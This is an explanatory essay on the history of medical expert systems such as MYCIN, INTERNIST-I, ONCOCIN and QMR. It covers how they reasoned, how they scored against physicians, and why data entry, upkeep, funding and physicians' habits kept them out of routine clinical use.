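# Why medical expert systems like MYCIN and INTERNIST rarely reached clinical use

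## What the programs did and how they scored in tests

A medical expert system is a computer program that gives advice in one field of medicine. It reasons from knowledge that its builders took from specialists or the medical literature and wrote down by hand. Two of the best-known date from the 1970s. MYCIN, from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections. INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, diagnosed illnesses across internal medicine. Neither program entered routine care. Poor advice would be the obvious explanation, so this section first describes how each program arrived at its advice and how that advice compared with doctors' decisions on the same cases.

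The Stanford group, which began work in 1972, included Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, Bruce Buchanan, an artificial intelligence researcher, and Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter on the project's origins, says that an expert system should give expert-level answers to hard problems, be understandable to people, and take in new knowledge easily. To meet the last requirement, expert systems keep medical facts and rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine, the program that reasons over them. The builders can then correct a rule without rewriting the program that uses it.

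### How MYCIN reasoned

A laboratory often needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the bacterium in a patient's blood. A very sick patient cannot wait that long for a drug, so the physician has to choose one from early clues. Many physicians chose badly. The Stanford group cited a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of a 500-bed community hospital, where an expert panel reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on antimicrobial drugs. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

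The group first planned a program to monitor prescriptions and warn about bad ones. This would have required links to three separate Stanford computer systems, for the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and bacteriology. Partly to avoid this work, the group chose a consultation model instead, in which the clinician answers the program's questions about a patient and then receives advice, as with a consulting specialist.

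MYCIN's knowledge base held about 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978. RULE036, which van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, used as his example, comes to this in plain English:

> If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that records how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion.

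MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the goal and working back to the data that would establish it. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, traced the opening of a consultation, which runs roughly like this:

1. The goal is to recommend treatment, and the top rule applies only if the patient has an organism that requires treatment. The program must find out whether there is one.
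2. Another rule states that an organism requires treatment if it goes with significant disease. The program must now find out whether the organism is significant.
3. A further rule states that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, such as the blood. The program needs to know where the sample came from.
4. No rule can infer the source of a sample, so the program asks the physician.

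The program then used the answer to evaluate the rules further up the chain. If the physician did not know the answer, the program skipped the rule and tried others. If the answer made one condition of a rule false, the program dropped the rule without checking its remaining conditions. The physician could type WHY at any question to see the rule that had prompted it.

In van Melle's sample consultation, the patient was a 55-year-old man with gram-negative rods in his blood. After about fifty questions, the program listed four organisms that might be causing the infection and recommended a single drug, gentamicin, to cover all four, with a dose calculated from the patient's weight.

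### How INTERNIST-I reasoned

INTERNIST-I had to cover a far wider field. Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine at Pittsburgh, built the knowledge base with the help of students, and the computer scientist Harry Pople led the work on the reasoning. By 1982 the knowledge base held profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, which ranged from symptoms to laboratory results. Randolph Miller, one of the students, recalled in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that Myers, who was famous for his memory, nonetheless relied on the published literature and listed a finding under a disease only if two separate groups had reported it.

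Each finding in a disease profile has two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a physician who sees the finding should suspect the disease. A 0 means the finding is too common to suggest any particular disease, and a 5 means it proves the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is an estimate of how many patients with the disease have the finding, from very few to essentially all.

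Jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes, has the numbers 1 and 3 under alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking. The 1 means that alcoholic hepatitis is a rare or unusual cause of jaundice. The 3 means that roughly half of all patients with alcoholic hepatitis have jaundice. Jaundice also has an import, a number from 1 to 5 that measures how much a finding needs explaining and stays the same whatever the disease. A physician can easily disregard a finding with an import of 1, but the final diagnosis must account for one with an import of 5.

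The program turned these numbers into points for and against each disease. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, published the weights:

| Value | Patient has a finding the disease explains (evoking strength) | Patient lacks a finding the disease should produce (frequency) | Patient has a finding the disease does not explain (import) |
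|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

INTERNIST added 4 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis if the patient had jaundice and subtracted 7 if the patient was known not to have it. It ranked the diseases by total score and then identified which ones competed with the top-ranked disease. Two diseases competed if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them explained alone. If the top disease led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points, the program accepted it as the diagnosis. Otherwise it asked more questions and scored the diseases again.

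Pople (1982), in *Internist-I transcript*, annotated a session about a man with chronic alcoholism, fever, jaundice, signs of kidney trouble and a history of contact with small mammals. The program began with a group of liver diseases that included alcoholic hepatitis. It asked about four kinds of abdominal pain, and all four answers were negative. On the published weights, three of those answers lowered the score for alcoholic hepatitis by a total of 15 points. Leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals, then ranked first, and shaking chills and a positive antibody test confirmed it. The program set aside the findings that leptospirosis explained and started again on the rest. It concluded that the infection had reached the liver, but 20 or more further questions about the kidneys led to no conclusion.

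### Three evaluations of MYCIN

The Stanford group formally evaluated MYCIN three times and compared the results in *The Problem of Evaluation*. All three evaluations used prepared written cases, and no patient's care depended on the program's answers.

The first two studies of MYCIN concerned bacteremia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. For his 1974 dissertation, Shortliffe asked five infectious disease faculty and fellows at Stanford to review the program's advice on 15 cases. They approved of just under 75% of it. Critics pointed out that the reviewers came from Stanford, where MYCIN was built, so the second study, in the mid-1970s, had five evaluators from Stanford and five from other centres read the charts of 15 patients. Some evaluators took more than a year to return their forms. The group had refined the rules considerably between the two studies, but approval was again about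 75%.

The group found this discouraging, because it had wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients. But it couldn't tell whether 75% was a bad score, because no human specialist had taken the same test. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and some seem to have been biased against it for that reason. One doubted that the machine had an "adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

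The third study fixed both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. These had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases.

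MYCIN and eight people at Stanford received the same written summaries and had to choose drugs before anyone had identified the cause. The eight were five infectious disease faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment that the county hospital had actually given served as a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions in random order and in a uniform format, without knowing that one of the ten prescribers was a program.

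| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which a majority of the evaluators (five or more of the eight) accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
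| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, with scores from 42.5% to 62.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, which is too little to rank one above the other. Yu and colleagues wrote only that MYCIN "compares favorably" with the Stanford specialists, and the table supports that. The county hospital's own doctors did as well as MYCIN on two of the three measures, but they did so by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none.

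MYCIN got the top score with only 65%, mostly because the evaluators disagreed with one another. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the Stanford group, reanalysed the ratings and found that two evaluators, given the same prescription for the same patient, agreed on whether it was acceptable only 59% of the time. He also scored the evaluators' own treatment choices by their colleagues' votes. They averaged about 70%, and half of them did better than MYCIN. MYCIN was therefore close to the level of nationally known experts as judged by each other, and the 90% target was probably out of anyone's reach. The evaluators also disagreed in the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority. In each, it had prescribed penicillin alone where many of them wanted a second drug or a different pair, and in one, four of the eight had prescribed exactly what MYCIN did.

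Someone outside the project chose the ten cases, so the builders could not pick ones that favoured their own program. The cases were also hard enough to separate specialists from beginners, whereas nearly everyone might have scored high on routine ones. On this evidence, MYCIN could choose drugs for difficult meningitis about as well as the specialists at a leading hospital when both worked from the same page of text.

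The sample cannot be used to estimate MYCIN's error rate for ordinary patients. The ten cases were not drawn at random, and even if they had been, a program that missed the treatable cause in one case in four would still have covered it in all ten, as MYCIN did, about 6% of the time. The study also provides little evidence about MYCIN's advice on other infections. It left much of the clinical work untested, because a physician had already examined each patient, decided what mattered and written it down, and MYCIN's advice depended on the quality of that summary. Finding out whether patients would have fared better would require a trial in which clinicians use the program while treating real patients. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that acceptance by physicians, effect on patient care, cost and legal implications were still open questions.

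### INTERNIST-I on nineteen published cases

The Pittsburgh group gave INTERNIST a harder test. The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints case records from the Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an invited expert, the discussant, reasons through a puzzling case before a pathologist reveals the answer. Miller and colleagues took 19 cases from 1969, a year they had never used while developing the program, and entered only the facts given to the discussant. They could then compare the program's diagnoses with those of the discussant and the hospital's clinicians. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

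| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, offered as the leading possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses named that were wrong | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-I found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, the clinicians found 28 and the discussants found 35. Miller and colleagues called the program's performance similar in quality to that of the clinicians and inferior to that of the discussants. That is fair on the totals, but a little generous if one counts only the diagnoses each stated outright, where the program got 17 and the clinicians 23.

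The choice of cases also helped the program. The group went through 42 published case records and kept the 19 in which the knowledge base contained every major diagnosis. It reasoned that a program cannot find a disease it has no profile for, and that the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the rest. This makes sense as a test of the program's reasoning, but a physician with a real patient does not know in advance whether the disease is in the knowledge base. In 23 of the 42 cases, at least one major diagnosis was not. The group estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a case has three such diagnoses, the chance that all of them are covered is at most 42%.

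The errors had identifiable causes, several of them more fundamental than missing entries. The most common, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case the program attributed a patient's low blood potassium to a brain disorder that follows liver failure. Low potassium helps to cause that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. In another case it could not tell whether a swollen pancreas or a swollen liver was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient who had pancreatitis. The program also had almost no way to represent time. Miller gave the example of appendicitis, which develops within hours, and Crohn's disease, a long-lasting bowel inflammation. The two histories could be identical in INTERNIST-I except for the word "acute" or "chronic" attached to the abdominal pain.

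Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use and called it a research tool. The common claim that early expert systems performed well therefore fits MYCIN better than INTERNIST-I. The two results are not directly comparable, though. MYCIN covered a single kind of infection, and its main score measured the approval of experts, who could be wrong. INTERNIST-I covered all of internal medicine, and its judges were mostly pathologists who had tissue to examine.

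### Nine steps from design to general release

The Stanford group believed that work remained after a program scored well in tests. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps that an expert system goes through on the way to general use. The right-hand column below adds where the two programs stopped.

| Step | Content | Where the programs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design, with long-range goals stated | |
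| 2 | First prototype, to show that the idea is feasible | |
| 3 | Refinement on informal test cases | |
| 4 | Structured evaluation of performance | MYCIN passed and stopped here. INTERNIST-I stopped here without passing. |
| 5 | Structured evaluation of acceptability to users | |
| 6 | Extended service in a prototype setting | |
| 7 | Follow-up studies of large-scale usefulness | |
| 8 | Changes that allow wide distribution | |
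| 9 | General release, with firm plans for maintenance and updating | |

Few systems reached Step 4. The group wrote that many never left Step 3 and that essentially none had gone through a formal evaluation at Step 5. A program that does poorly at Step 4 goes back to Step 3 for more work, as INTERNIST-I did when the Pittsburgh group began to redesign it under the name CADUCEUS.

MYCIN's advice, by contrast, had held up. The Stanford group argued that if a program passes Step 4 and users then reject it at Step 5, the fault must lie in something other than its decisions, such as the way it converses with the physician or the terminal it runs on. This goes a little too far, because a program that chooses the right drug from a careful summary may choose the wrong one from what a busy physician types in, and a test on written cases would not reveal the difference. Still, the argument drew the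 group's attention to the physician using the program, whom none of the three evaluations had studied.

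## Data entry and the working day of a clinic

The Stanford group had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. It stopped developing the program in 1978, although a clinical test would have taken little further work. The group explained in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of its book on the project, that it "knew the program was likely to be unacceptable" to physicians for practical reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Most of these reasons concern what a single consultation would have required of a physician at work.

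### A consultation with MYCIN

To consult MYCIN before prescribing an antibiotic, a physician would have had to find a free terminal and log on to SUMEX-AIM, the Stanford computer on which the program ran. *Seeds of AI* (1980), a booklet about the projects that used SUMEX-AIM, describes it as a nationally shared computer, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and reserved for designing AI programs for biomedicine. The computer slowed down when many people were using it.

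MYCIN would then have asked 50 or 60 questions, and the physician would have typed an answer to each. To reduce typing, the program accepted the first few letters of an answer and corrected obvious spelling mistakes. But many of the questions asked for laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held, some of them in the same building. The physician would have had to copy these in, because the MYCIN group considered linking the program to those computers but lacked the resources. The group also doubted that a research machine could give physicians a reliable service even with a link. When the machine was heavily loaded, MYCIN paused between questions. A consultation could then have lasted 30 minutes or even an hour, and most clinicians would rather have phoned a specialist.

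Better medical knowledge would have made the consultation even longer. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, notes that the number of questions rose as the knowledge base grew. The group tried to keep the number down. If the evidence for one condition of a rule did not exceed 0.2, MYCIN asked nothing about the remaining conditions. MYCIN also had a rule that male patients were not pregnant, which kept it from pursuing pointless questions before establishing the patient's sex.

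### Why MYCIN led the conversation

MYCIN's users could only answer the program's questions in the order it set, so they could not begin with the facts that seemed most important, as a physician usually does when phoning a specialist.

MYCIN's designers chose backward chaining, in which the program asks for the facts it needs, in large part because computers of the 1970s were poor at understanding ordinary English. When the program asked where a sample came from, it only had to recognise a one- or two-word answer, rather than make sense of whatever a physician wrote to describe the patient.

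The group had expected a program that misunderstood English to annoy physicians, but the design it chose instead was annoying in another way. A physician might know from the start that some fact made MYCIN's current line of questions pointless, but still have to keep answering until the program reached the question about that fact. The order of the questions would have mattered a good deal to a physician with other patients waiting, although it made no difference to the logic, since MYCIN eventually covered everything relevant to its rules.

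Alain Bonnet, a postdoctoral researcher who visited the group in the mid-1970s, tried to solve the problem with BAOBAB, a program that read a written description of the patient at the start of the session. Most of the facts it picked out were correct, but it missed many others, and the group never added it to MYCIN.

### INTERNIST-I and later systems

INTERNIST-I took even longer. Miller estimated that a typical case took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time. Unlike MYCIN, it let the clinician begin by entering the patient's findings, but each finding had to match the program's own vocabulary, which eventually contained about 5,000 entries such as "abdomen pain right upper quadrant". The clinician had to translate the case into these terms, type it in and wait while the program slowly worked through it. INTERNIST-I also ran on SUMEX-AIM, where an account required the support of an NIH grant.

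Miller came to think that the Pittsburgh group had also misjudged what clinicians wanted. He called INTERNIST-I's approach the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the clinician hands over the whole case and waits for an answer. But most clinicians could still do some of the diagnostic work themselves when a case was difficult. The program's successor for personal computers, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), therefore answered narrower questions, in seconds or a few minutes.

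These accounts all come from people who built the two programs, but there is some evidence from elsewhere. In a literature review, *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology*, Alder, Michel and colleagues (2014) found 25 systems for diagnosing diseases of the joints and related tissues. In tests, the systems diagnosed between 43.1% and 99.9% of cases correctly. Alder and colleagues found no article on how any of them performed in routine care, though a system can be in use without a published report, and one team had reported building its system into a clinic's computer records. Two teams named the time needed to enter data as the most limiting factor. Two is a small number, but neither team relied on Stanford's overloaded computer, and both came to much the same view as the Stanford group.

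### A need that physicians did not feel

Physicians might put up with a slow program if they badly wanted its advice. The Stanford group had good reason to think they needed it, because the 1972 hospital review had found so much irrational prescribing. But most physicians seemed satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics. The group also suspected that doctors at a teaching hospital needed less help than others, or at least did not want it. It ended up designing a program mainly for physicians outside the universities, whom it did not meet daily.

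The consultation model did not help, because it required physicians to ask a machine for expert advice. The group had at first believed that people would adopt a program if it performed well and solved an important problem, a view it called the "better mousetrap" theory and later described as naive.

All this was the group's impression, as the group had not measured how physicians felt. It had other reasons to stop. Its infectious disease specialists, Axline and Yu, were leaving Stanford. After three years of NIH support for MYCIN, the group could find money for the AI research but not for the medical side. The researchers had also found several faults in the program's computer science and preferred to work on them in a new system.

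The group maintained that it could have tested MYCIN despite all this, and that practical obstacles stopped it. A faster and more convenient MYCIN would probably have reached the wards for a trial, but it is much less clear that it would have stayed in routine use. It covered too few infections to be worth a hospital's money, and widening its knowledge would have required the specialists and funding that the group had just lost.

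### What physicians said they wanted

*An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the group's 1980 survey of physicians about computer consultation, which received 146 replies. Of the respondents, 85 had registered for a two-day Stanford course on AI in medicine and made up 90% of the physicians on it. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians, a response rate of 41%.

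The questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of a consultation program. The table gives the average ratings for seven of them, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| Rank (of 15) | The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| 2 | be accessible at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 9 | take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
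| 10 | respond to voice and not require typing | 0.26 |
| 13 | never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| 15 | become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The physicians would accept a program that made mistakes, but they wanted to know the reasons for its advice. They treat human consultants much the same way, and a physician who acts on advice remains responsible for the result.

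MYCIN could explain its reasoning through its WHY command, but it went unused. The group never offered it to physicians on a ward, so its disuse is not evidence that physicians do not care about explanations. It also failed to meet their second demand, that a program be available at any time and place. Explanations were therefore not enough to get MYCIN into use, but a program without them might have done worse.

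The survey is a poor guide to how much effort physicians would tolerate. They ranked ease of use ninth and freedom from typing tenth. Of 17 possible effects of consultation programs, they thought wasting physicians' time was the least likely, though a session with MYCIN could have taken an hour. Most of them were probably rating a program they had only imagined, as 46% had no experience of computing. The survey also included 29 non-physicians on the course who worked in medical research or medical computing. They gave ease of use an average rating of 1.19, against the physicians' 0.35, perhaps because more of them had spent time at a terminal.

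The sample was also skewed, because the people on the course had chosen to attend, most of the physicians in the random sample did not reply, and nearly everyone had ties to a university. This matters more for the answers about the likely effects of computers than for the table above. Physicians in private practice were more pessimistic than academics about those effects, but different groups of physicians made similar demands.

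Teach and Shortliffe advised designers to change clinical practice as little as possible and, ideally, to have the program take over a task that physicians already performed. This was good advice, though it seems to be based more on the group's experience with MYCIN than on the ratings for ease of use.

### ONCOCIN in the cancer clinic

By then the group was already building ONCOCIN on this principle. The program advised physicians who were giving chemotherapy under protocols, the detailed treatment plans of experimental studies. Design work began in July 1979, and Stanford's oncology clinic started using the program in May 1981. According to *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, the project aimed both to do AI research and to produce a tool useful in the clinic.

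Chemotherapy suited the second aim well. The protocol documents already set out most of the rules the program needed, and physicians already recorded each visit in a column of a paper form called a flow sheet. ONCOCIN showed this form on a screen, and physicians filled it in there instead of on paper.

On the morning of a visit, the computer printed a summary of the patient's diagnosis, expected treatment and recent abnormal results. After examining the patient, the physician filled in the day's column at a terminal. The physician could enter the items in any order and leave any of them blank except the white cell count, the platelet count and details of recent radiation treatment. A 21-key pad, with numbers arranged as on a push-button telephone, replaced most of the typing.

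One part of the program collected the physician's answers while another worked out the treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready by the time the physician finished. The physician accepted or changed it. A printer near the terminal then produced the progress note, the written record of the visit, for the physician to check and sign. Another printer at the front desk printed the list of tests and the date of the next appointment. The session at the terminal took 5 to 7 minutes, and physicians could learn the system in half an hour.

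The physicians still had complaints. At first, ONCOCIN annoyed them by interrupting with questions about facts that were not on the flow sheet, so the group moved the questions to a later part of the form and made them optional. The program also required physicians to justify even small changes to a dose, such as one made to suit the size of a pill. The group then set a range for each drug within which no justification was needed. Users suggested the progress note, which immediately made the program more attractive because they no longer had to dictate one.

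These reactions came from physicians using the program with patients, so they are better evidence about effort than the survey is. They concerned interruptions, paperwork and time. They provide little evidence about the value of explanations, because ONCOCIN already displayed a short justification for each dose it recommended.

The complaints about doses also raised the question of whether the program should give advice before the physician had proposed a plan. By 1983 Langlotz and Shortliffe were experimenting with a critiquing model for ONCOCIN, in which the physician states a plan and the program comments only if it rates the plan clearly inferior to its own. A physician with a sound plan would get no comment, and no physician would have to ask the program what to do. Critiquing still requires data, because a program needs much the same facts to judge a plan as to make one. ONCOCIN had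 those facts only because physicians were filling in the flow sheet anyway.

The group also studied how ONCOCIN affected physicians' attitudes, the completeness and accuracy of their records, and the quality of their treatment decisions. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* mentions these studies without giving their results. The chapter establishes that physicians in a busy clinic would use an expert system during ordinary visits, but not whether their patients fared better.

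The group expected to add all of Stanford's protocols to ONCOCIN, move it to a dedicated workstation and then install it at other centres. It thought the program could be fully part of the clinic "within the next few years". ONCOCIN did not spread in this way, and in the second half of the 1980s the group still listed dissemination among its research goals.

The way ONCOCIN ran at Stanford suggests why. Its 29 designers included oncologists who then helped introduce it to their colleagues. A data manager trained the physicians, kept the records up to date and was on hand whenever the system was running. Another hospital would have needed someone to do the same. The team also had to encode and test each protocol before releasing it. Until it had finished them all, physicians used the computer for some patients and paper for the rest, so using the program was not yet routine in the clinic.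 A similar system would have been harder still to introduce in most other branches of medicine, because physicians there had no form that they already filled in at every visit and that contained nearly everything the program needed.

### PUFF and HELP

ONCOCIN differed from MYCIN in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much data entry mattered by itself. PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, is a cleaner comparison. The Stanford group had removed the knowledge of infections from MYCIN and called the remaining reasoning program EMYCIN. PUFF combined EMYCIN with new rules about the lungs. It took its measurements directly from the laboratory's instruments, so no physician had to type them in.

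PUFF used MYCIN's method of reasoning and became a working tool in the lung laboratory of a San Francisco hospital, so the method was no obstacle to routine use. But PUFF had an easier task, because the instruments supplied most of the data it needed and the laboratory had to write a report on each test anyway. MYCIN also depended on facts that no instrument recorded, such as how sick the patient was on a scale of 1 to 4. Links to the laboratory computers would have shortened its list of questions considerably, but a physician would still have had to answer the rest.

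The HELP system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City applied the same idea to a whole hospital. Its medical rules worked on the hospital's computer records, so a new laboratory result could trigger advice without anyone asking for a consultation. HELP remained in use there for decades. But such a system needed computer records, which few hospitals had in the 1970s and 1980s.

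## Upkeep, clinical trials and legal responsibility

Even on a fast computer that already held every laboratory result, MYCIN would have needed someone to keep its medical knowledge up to date, and after 1978 nobody did. The Stanford group kept the program only for demonstrations and student projects. Over the next five years, third-generation cephalosporins came into use. These antibiotics act against a wide range of bacteria and are less toxic than older drugs, and *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* records that they had a profound effect on how physicians treated several common infections. MYCIN had no rules for them, so it was out of date by 1983, although it had matched specialists in the 1979 study.

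### Why MYCIN aged faster than INTERNIST-I

INTERNIST-I's knowledge lasted much longer because it covered the findings that diseases produce rather than the best treatments. Miller estimates that half of what is known about the best treatments goes out of date in a few years, as new drugs appear and opinion shifts about the old ones. For knowledge of the findings that an untreated disease produces, he puts that time at decades to centuries. From long experience of maintaining the INTERNIST-I knowledge base, he estimated that 1 to 3% of the known findings for a typical disease change each year.

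At that rate, half the findings would change in roughly 23 to 69 years. If treatments instead have a half-life of three years, about a fifth of the advice goes out of date each year, and less than a third is still good after five. Many of MYCIN's rules were for identifying bacteria and would have aged slowly. But every consultation ended in the choice of a drug, which was the advice physicians came for and the part that aged fastest.

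Even slow change added up across internal medicine. An average disease profile had 85 findings, so 500 profiles held some 42,500 entries, of which about 400 to 1,300 would need attention every year. Neglecting them harmed diagnosis. Myers explained in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that if a profile lacked a finding, the program had to treat it as one the disease never caused. When a patient with the disease had that finding, it counted against the correct diagnosis.

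Profiling a new disease took more than one attempt. When Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia, was identified in 1976–77, the only sources for its profile were scattered reports of single patients. Larger studies appeared in 1979 and 1980, and Myers then redid the profile from scratch.

### Fifty person-years of work

A volunteer, often a senior medical student, began each INTERNIST disease profile by reading the textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles. This took two to four weeks of full-time work. A seminar led by Myers then reviewed the profile. For 500 diseases, the reading alone comes to about 20 to 40 person-years. Miller put the total, including maintenance, at about 50 person-years by the time he wrote his history.

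The group's procedure also called for reviewing the literature on each disease again every five to ten years. If each review took as long as the original reading, the work would take two to eight people full time for as long as the program was in use. The total of 50 person-years is too small for this, so the group must have reviewed the literature faster the second time or less often than it intended.

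Volunteers attracted by Myers's reputation did much of the work. In the early 1990s Nunzia Giuse, a physician on the project, tested whether people elsewhere could do it too. She and her colleagues gave experts at seven distant sites the same 109 articles on perinephric abscess, a collection of pus beside the kidney, and the experts produced very similar profiles. The test covered only one disease, and the experts did not have to find the articles, but the result suggests that the work could have continued without Myers if someone had paid for it.

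MYCIN's rules were harder to extend. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, pointed out that whoever writes a rule has to anticipate how it will interact with every other rule. As a system grew, new knowledge interfered with old in ways that were unexpected and hard to repair.

The Stanford group put one person, whom *Major Lessons from This Work* calls a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. It also tried to build tools that would let medical experts maintain the rules by themselves, but had little success. The experts still needed a knowledge engineer, someone who turns a specialist's knowledge into rules a program can use. A hospital that adopted MYCIN would have needed someone in each role, or a supplier that employed them.

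### Who would pay

No agency wanted to fund this work. Government agencies with a clinical mission wanted finished programs for hospitals and military bases. After MYCIN's first demonstration on blood infections, they expected the program to be ready for the wards as soon as someone added rules for other infections, and they seemed to think those rules could be made by copying sentences from textbooks. Other agencies accepted that more research was needed, but the group could not persuade them that it had to be both medical and computational. The group then split the work into separate proposals, and the National Science Foundation and two military research agencies funded the AI half.

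MYCIN also ran only in Interlisp, a programming language that needed computers few hospitals could afford. A related Stanford program had just been converted to another language, so the group knew that this took a great deal of work by someone who knew the code intimately. The work made sense only if many people were going to use the result.

Miller describes a similar problem that arises once a program works. Research agencies regard further work on it as "ongoing development" and stop funding it. The project must then rely on its home institution for money, give the program away and collect small maintenance fees, or sell it. The Pittsburgh group split over what to build before it sold its program.

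### CADUCEUS

Harry Pople began a new design, which he called INTERNIST-II and then CADUCEUS, to correct the faults that the 1982 evaluation had exposed. It was meant to take account of how an illness develops over time, where in the body it lies and how severe it is. This required a much richer knowledge base, and Myers went back to the literature to build one.

Myers needed to know when each finding appeared and how severe it was, but few published series of patients recorded either, and authors had no common way of describing them. He eventually remarked that he had already put ten years of work into INTERNIST-I's knowledge base and did not have another "person-century" left in him. He and Miller returned to the existing profiles.

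According to Miller, CADUCEUS never got the knowledge it depended on. Some encyclopedias say it was finished in the mid-1980s, but Miller's account is more credible because he was there, although he had also taken the other side in the split. Schwartz and his co-authors wrote in 1987 that programs of this type were also too slow to be practical when they reasoned through causes in full detail, even on the fast computers of the time.

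### QMR on the desktop

QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-I, grew out of Miller's monthly task of printing the whole knowledge base, several hundred pages, for Myers. When the IBM personal computer arrived, Miller wrote programs that let Myers sort and search it on a screen instead, and then added diagnostic methods like those of INTERNIST-I. The group thus kept the knowledge it had gathered over years of reading and replaced the part that physicians had found slow.

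In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and Fred Masarie, a physician who wrote QMR with him, partly blamed developers' early ambitions, including their own, for the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. QMR left the physician in charge. For example, when a user entered just fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, the program quickly returned 135 possible diagnoses, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. It could also list the findings for and against a diagnosis the physician already had in mind, along with the facts still worth checking.

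The group gave free copies of QMR to physicians who took a tutorial of three half-days at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. Many had expected functions that the program lacked and had not thought of the ones it had. An hour's lecture did not correct these expectations. Physicians kept using the program only if they sat down with an experienced user and worked on problems of their own.

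In 1990 Masarie left the university to found a company that sold QMR. First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and by the time Miller wrote his history the program was off the market. He suspected the company had not trained customers well enough. That is plausible given what happened at the tutorials, but Miller had written the program and received royalties from it. Another possible explanation, less flattering to him, is that QMR did not help physicians enough to be worth the effort of using it.

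QMR's competitors did not take over its market either. Miller (1994) accepted in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems* that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but he thought this gave a misleading picture of the field's progress. *Diagnostic Support* (1999), a commentary on the INTERNIST-I paper, reported that several systems were on sale but that no large one had caught on in internal medicine.

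### Testing the physician together with the program

It is hard to tell from the score of a program like QMR how much it helps physicians. The physician has to decide what to enter, notice the right diagnosis in the list the program returns, and then act on it. A program that often finds the correct diagnosis is of little use if physicians overlook it, and a weaker program might help more if it reminds them of a disease they had forgotten. Miller therefore argued that the final test must take place in real care, with clinicians using the program for its intended purpose.

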